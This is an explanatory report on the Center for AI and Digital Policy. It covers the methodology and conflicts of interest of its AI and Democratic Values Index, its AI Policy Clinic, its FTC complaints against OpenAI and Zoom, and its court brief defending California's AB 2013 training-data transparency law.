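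In 2020, CAIDP gave Rwanda a yes for implementing the human rights declaration even though Freedom House rated it "not free". Since the 2022 index, CAIDP has based this answer on Freedom House's labels of free, partly free and not free. This makes the scoring more consistent, but it also makes the answer depend on Freedom House's cut-offs. The first edition reported the same Freedom House score, 32 out of 100, for Thailand and Turkey, yet Thailand was "partly free" and Turkey "not free". Under the new rule they would presumably get different marks.

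### Scoring a treaty that CAIDP campaigns for

CAIDP helped shape the Council of Europe convention, campaigned for it through AI-Treaty-Now, and now gives countries credit for endorsing it. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* describes close work with the Council since drafting began. CAIDP says that, in general, it chose its questions to measure countries against established international norms. A binding treaty on AI and human rights is a reasonable norm to include, and anyone can check who has signed it, so a biased scorer would have little room to distort the answer.

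The bias comes from the choice of question. A government might protect people well through its own laws and still decline to sign the treaty, perhaps because it thinks the treaty is too weak on private companies, a criticism CAIDP has also made. That government would lose as much as one point, which was enough to change tiers in 2020. The index is better understood as a measure of agreement with CAIDP's programme, much of which has wide support, than as a neutral measure of how well a country governs AI.

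Rotenberg said that 45 countries had signed or ratified the treaty, whereas the Dutch treaty register listed 21 signatories in October 2026. He apparently counted every EU member state because the EU had signed. If the scorers do the same, an EU country gets the point even if it has not signed.

CAIDP also advises governments, including some that it rates. In Carnegie Council's *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance*, Hickok described work for international bodies and some national agencies. There is no evidence that its advice has improved any government's score, but CAIDP could reduce concern about such influence by publishing a list of the governments it advises next to their ratings.

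### The AI Policy Clinic

The index relies on researchers trained in the clinic. Rotenberg credited the 2026 edition to more than 1,400 of them, from over 120 countries. CAIDP had four employees in 2024, too few to produce a report of this size without them.

The clinic has run groups in spring and fall terms, and participants do research, writing and analysis. Teaching fellows manage the clinic, and team leaders coordinate the research teams. Many participants are well into their careers. The spring 2026 policy group included a privacy lawyer who had worked for Ukraine's largest bank, a Canadian psychotherapist who wrote guidelines on AI in counselling, and a computer science lecturer at Copperbelt University who was finishing a doctorate on the ethics of smart traffic lights.

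Participants can earn an AI policy certificate and then an advanced one, either with distinction, and CAIDP names some of them fellows, according to the biographies in its fall 2023 roster (CAIDP, 2023). Giuliano Borter, an adviser to the Swiss government on military strategy, earned both certificates with distinction, became a fellow in 2021 and later taught in the clinic. The rosters don't describe how CAIDP selects applicants, how many hours of work it expects or what earns a distinction, so it is hard to judge how demanding the certificates are.

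Participants can work in three groups. The research group is the largest and does the general research and writing. The policy group prepares submissions to governments and has seven teams, most assigned to an international body or bloc such as the OECD or the EU. The legal group works on American AI law. Its 12 members in summer 2026 were mostly students at American universities.

CAIDP's policy group, which lobbies governments, complicates the question of neutrality because at least one of its fellows has also worked on the ratings. According to CAIDP's *FALL 2025 Research Group* (2025), Aysu Dericioğlu Egemen, a patent attorney who teaches in Istanbul, was a policy group fellow and had contributed to the index's section on Hong Kong. Her work also shows that contributors don't always cover their own countries, which may reduce national bias but can also mean less local knowledge.

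The clinic has grown quickly. CAIDP counted almost 200 people from more than 60 countries in its 2023 research group. The fall 2023 roster lists about 230 names, excluding staff and teaching fellows. By April 2025, CAIDP credited more than 1,000 clinic participants with work on the index, and in May 2026 Rotenberg put the whole research network at 2,000. These figures measure different things, and none is the number of graduates, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate.

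Several people on the fall 2023 roster now help run CAIDP. Yoder, a participant that term, was editing the index by 2025. Ren Bin Lee Dixon went on to coordinate the policy group and helped present the 2026 index. Grace Thomson, then a teaching fellow, now directs the clinic. Some of the sharper criticism of CAIDP has also come from its own trainees. Heramb Podar, who called existential risk the guidelines' blind spot, was on the same roster.

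### Evidence of influence

CAIDP says that policymakers, researchers and civil society groups around the world use the index. Much of the praise CAIDP publishes comes from people with ties to it. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, called the index a "trusted global reference", and CAIDP gave him an award at the 2026 launch. Gabriela Ramos, who endorsed an earlier edition while at UNESCO, is honorary chair of ShadowC20, a CAIDP initiative launched at the same event. Wonki Min, another endorser, is a former director and was on the first research team.

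The same problem affects some outside publications. The World Privacy Forum's executive director had contributed to the index, which the group disclosed in its notice *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022). The index's editor and CAIDP's associate director wrote *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) for Tech Policy Press.

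Independent sources show that people in the field know the index. Whitford, reporting for the regulatory news service MLex, called it prominent. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares it with eight others, including indexes from Stanford University and the International Monetary Fund. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it and Freedom House's report on internet freedom as related work, but takes a different approach. The Utah legislature's website hosts the executive summary of the 2022 edition, so it reached at least one group of lawmakers.

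None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of its rating. The best evidence would be a minister's statement or an official document that cites the rating as a reason for a reform. The clinic's effect is just as hard to measure, because many participants already worked in law, government or technology policy before joining. Its clearest result so far is that former trainees now do much of CAIDP's work.

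## Public statements by Kisselburgh and by CAIDP

Kisselburgh has seldom spoken for CAIDP in public. Hickok and Rotenberg are named on its best-known interventions. Besides the October 2023 conversation, Kisselburgh has three listed appearances, all as a moderator. Her fullest published statement on AI policy is still the 2021 article on an AI bill of rights, which she wrote with Rotenberg.

### Kisselburgh's appearances

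On 4 May 2021, Kisselburgh interviewed Cade Metz, a New York Times technology reporter, about *Genius Makers*, his book on the people who brought AI to Google and Facebook. CAIDP's *A Conversation with book author and NYT Reporter Cade Metz* lists her as chair of ACM's Technology Policy Council. The notice describes the book and the speakers but doesn't include her questions or views. The interview was part of a series with several hosts. Hickok had interviewed Shalini Kantayya, director of the documentary *Coded Bias*, a month earlier, according to CAIDP's *AI Policy Events*.

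Her other two appearances were at CAIDP's spring conferences in Washington, where she ran the hour-long panel for its AI Policy Leader Awards. The awards cover academia, business, civil society and government. CAIDP listed her without a title at the 6 April 2023 event. The winners that year were Stuart Russell, the business author Beena Ammanath, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe.

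By 4 April 2024, CAIDP was calling Kisselburgh its chair. Her panel that day consisted of Anu Bradford, Gabriela Ramos, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, which works on AI policy in Africa.

Some awards went to officials whose institutions wrote rules that CAIDP promotes. Kleijssen's organisation was negotiating the AI convention when he won, and Ramos worked at UNESCO, whose AI recommendation CAIDP monitors. It isn't known whether Kisselburgh helped choose any of the winners. Only the programmes survive from the two panels, and they are evidence that she took part but don't record her opinions.

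### ACM's positions and CAIDP's

Kisselburgh is connected to several statements on AI through her years at ACM, but they are ACM positions written by its committees. AIWS mentioned two of them when it introduced her as chair of the Technology Policy Council. The first, on algorithmic transparency and accountability, dates from 2017, two years before she took that post. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the US policy group, was the spokesman in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*. The statement's seven principles include explanation, auditability and a way for people to seek redress, as ACM (2022) reminded the US government when commenting on its AI research plan.

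The second does fall within her term. On 30 June 2020, ACM's US committee called for an immediate suspension of facial recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's established rights. In the announcement from ACM (2020), committee chair James Hendler said the technology had many harmless uses and "a bright future" but was not yet "reliably unbiased enough" for decisions about people's lives, livelihoods or liberty.

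CAIDP wants a ban on facial surveillance and other mass biometric identification. It says the campaign grew out of research for its index, which found that facial surveillance was the use of AI most closely associated with the denial of fundamental rights. The two positions overlap, but more accurate software would meet much of Hendler's concern about bias while making mass surveillance more effective.

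Kisselburgh had a small part in a third ACM statement. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) lists her and Rotenberg among 15 people who gave "comments and other assistance". Kisselburgh was past chair of the council by then, and nothing shows which passages she commented on.

| Issue | ACM | CAIDP |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Suspend uses that could foreseeably harm rights | Ban facial surveillance and mass biometric identification |
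| Assessment before release | Developers should carry out extensive impact assessments | Regulators should require an independent assessment |
| Training data | Developers should document how they chose it | The law should make developers publish a summary |
| Trade secrets | May justify limiting access to qualified people, but not blocking outside scrutiny | Should not keep basic facts about training data from the public |
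| Environment | Systems should report their estimated carbon emissions | No principle on this in the Universal Guidelines |

The two organisations differ mainly in how they expect change to happen. ACM wrote mostly for the people who build and run systems and described its principles as "inspirational". It also asked policymakers to mandate audit trails, but left liability to the law. CAIDP asks regulators, legislatures and courts to impose duties on companies.

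### Hickok's testimony to Congress

CAIDP's busiest period of public advocacy began in March 2023. On 6 March the New York Times published a piece by Rotenberg and Hickok calling for US regulation of AI. Two days later Hickok, then CAIDP's chair and research director, testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. She answered no to the question in the hearing's title, whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". CAIDP quotes her as saying that the United States lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage the consequences.

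OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 a week after the hearing. CAIDP then shifted from asking Congress for new legislation to asking a regulator to apply existing law.

### The OpenAI complaint

Rotenberg and Hickok announced the plan in a letter dated 20 March 2023. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to "hit the pause button" on new commercial versions of GPT. Their letter came eight days before the better-known open letter in which technology and business leaders called for a halt to work on models more powerful than GPT-4. Rotenberg had filed similar complaints against Universal Tennis in 2017 and the hiring-software company HireVue in 2019.

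CAIDP filed its 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), on 30 March. Rotenberg signed as general counsel and Hickok as research director, along with research fellows Nidhi Sinha and Grace Thomson and research assistants Isabela Parisio and Christabel Randolph, but Kisselburgh did not sign.

The complaint rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, for instance through a claim that the company has no reasonable basis for making. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

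- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Most of the evidence about GPT-4 came from OpenAI. In its technical report and its system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, the company had acknowledged dangers including disinformation, weapons proliferation and demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 knowing of these dangers and without an independent assessment.

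These admissions are good evidence of what OpenAI knew, but they make deception harder to prove because the company had published the risks. CAIDP replied that no other industry could sell a product with so many known dangers and then disclaim responsibility. It also cited the FTC's advice that warning customers about misuse is not enough. These arguments support a claim of unfairness better than one of deception. But CAIDP's legal analysis quoted the unfairness test without weighing GPT-4's benefits against its harms, which the test's third condition requires.

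CAIDP also relied on FTC guidance that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and on the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines. It called the latter two "established public policies" and wrote that the FTC "is expected to" consider such policies. But under the statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, the FTC "may" consider public policies and can't use them as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The US government had endorsed the OECD principles, but the Universal Guidelines are a civil-society text that Rotenberg helped draft, so calling them established policy was an exaggeration.

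In its complaint, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial deployment of GPT. It wanted the FTC to require OpenAI to comply with the agency's guidance and undergo an independent assessment before any new release, with assessments continuing for as long as the product was in use. CAIDP also asked for a public system for reporting incidents and a rulemaking to set baseline standards for all generative AI products.

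*OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) described a coordinated effort by civil society groups. At the same time, the European consumer group BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said the public was not protected enough. Pachl had joined CAIDP's board that January, according to a CAIDP newsletter (2023), so BEUC's support was not entirely independent.

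### The FTC's response and the objections

The FTC was slow to respond in public. At one point CAIDP told the agency that it had not received an acknowledgement. CAIDP filed a supplement with new evidence on 10 July 2023, and shortly afterwards the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP (2023) called this "the investigation CAIDP requested" and said the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint. The timing and the overlap make it plausible that CAIDP had some influence, but the FTC had been publishing warnings about algorithms since 2016 and had its own reasons to investigate the most prominent AI company in the country.

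In November 2023 CAIDP sent the FTC a second, 37-page supplement and a letter to its chair, Lina Khan. CAIDP cited enforcement in other countries, new problems with ChatGPT and promises it said OpenAI had broken, and it urged the agency to issue an order. CAIDP's page on the case ends there and lists no order, settlement or decision to close the investigation. OpenAI kept releasing new models, so CAIDP did not get the halt it wanted.

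Some of the trade press saw the complaint as an attack on progress. Nicastro opened *AI Policy Group Wants FTC to Investigate OpenAI, Shut Down GPT-4 Innovation* by joking that OpenAI was apparently "having too much fun". Hickok and Rotenberg had anticipated this objection in their letter of 20 March. They wrote, "We favor growth and innovation," and added that AI offered many benefits but institutions and laws needed time to catch up.

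The remedies partly support them, since OpenAI could have resumed releases once it met the conditions. But the request had no time limit, and CAIDP was also asking the FTC to set up the independent assessments that OpenAI would have to undergo, so the pause could easily have lasted a long time. It would also have applied only to OpenAI while its competitors carried on, at least until the FTC finished the industry-wide rules. CAIDP had a reasonable case for an investigation but a much weaker one for an immediate halt.

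### The Zoom complaint

CAIDP filed its second, narrower FTC complaint of the year on 31 August 2023. It accused the video-meeting company Zoom of improperly collecting customers' data to train machine learning systems and of misleading them about it. CAIDP also warned that these systems were vulnerable to data breaches and could "mimic and manipulate human behavior". CAIDP's *In the Matter of Zoom* (2023) summarises the 45-page filing without naming who signed it.

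The legal basis was firmer in one respect, because Zoom was already under a 2020 consent order, a binding settlement with the FTC, and CAIDP alleged that the company had violated it. The FTC could therefore compare Zoom's conduct with specific commitments instead of deciding how a general ban on unfairness applied to a new technology.

CAIDP asked only for an investigation, but it pointed to two settlements, from 2021 and 2022, in which the FTC made companies delete data they had collected improperly and the algorithms they had built from it. CAIDP's page on the Zoom case doesn't report any action by the FTC.

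### State laws and training data

With no comprehensive federal AI law, CAIDP has put more effort into defending state laws. On 13 May 2025 it wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General, whose members enforce many of the laws at risk, to oppose preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. The House of Representatives was then considering a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate later removed the moratorium. CAIDP also had its own work to protect, as it had launched a California branch in 2024 to advise the state's lawmakers and agencies.

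The preemption letter was one of 17 statements that CAIDP listed between late February and early October 2025. Others went to congressional committees, the Dutch data protection authority, and the governments of India and Lesotho. Many of CAIDP's statements respond to open requests for comment, so the number of statements is better evidence of its effort than of its access to policymakers. CAIDP has also written several times to the leaders of the UN Human Rights Council to ask for a special rapporteur (an independent expert) on AI and human rights.

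CAIDP's most important legal intervention of 2026 concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026, a district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

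On 21 July 2026 CAIDP filed a brief supporting California's AI transparency law with the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers. They argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Undisclosed data can contain private information or illegal material. It can also contain the answers to evaluators' tests, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Their central claim is that outsiders can't reliably detect these problems "from model outputs alone".

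CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds a safety argument. CAIDP says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. This is a good argument for transparency in general but a weaker one for AB 2013, because a developer could report in its summary that it had filtered out dangerous material and readers would have no way to check. Checking would require independent evaluation, which CAIDP also calls for but AB 2013 does not provide.

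CAIDP responds to the trade-secret claim by arguing that the law doesn't require companies to publish source code, model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or every detail of a system's design. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures under the law. Those disclosures make it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would ruin a company, although they don't settle the constitutional questions. In July CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

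### Slowing frontier AI

A week after the brief, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

It is unclear whether CAIDP supports this proposal. Its clearest statement on the subject came during its 2023 OpenAI campaign, when Hickok and Rotenberg warned of "catastrophic outcomes" and wrote that people must assert control over the technology "before we lose control". CAIDP also lists an October 2025 event at the University of California, Berkeley, on AI "redlines", meaning limits that developers must not cross, but it doesn't state a position in the listing.

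The 2023 request was more drastic than the employees' statement because CAIDP wanted a regulator to stop one company immediately, whereas the employees want governments to be able to slow the whole field later. But it was also more limited, because it covered only commercial deployment. OpenAI could have kept training stronger models and using them internally, which a slowdown in development would have to cover.
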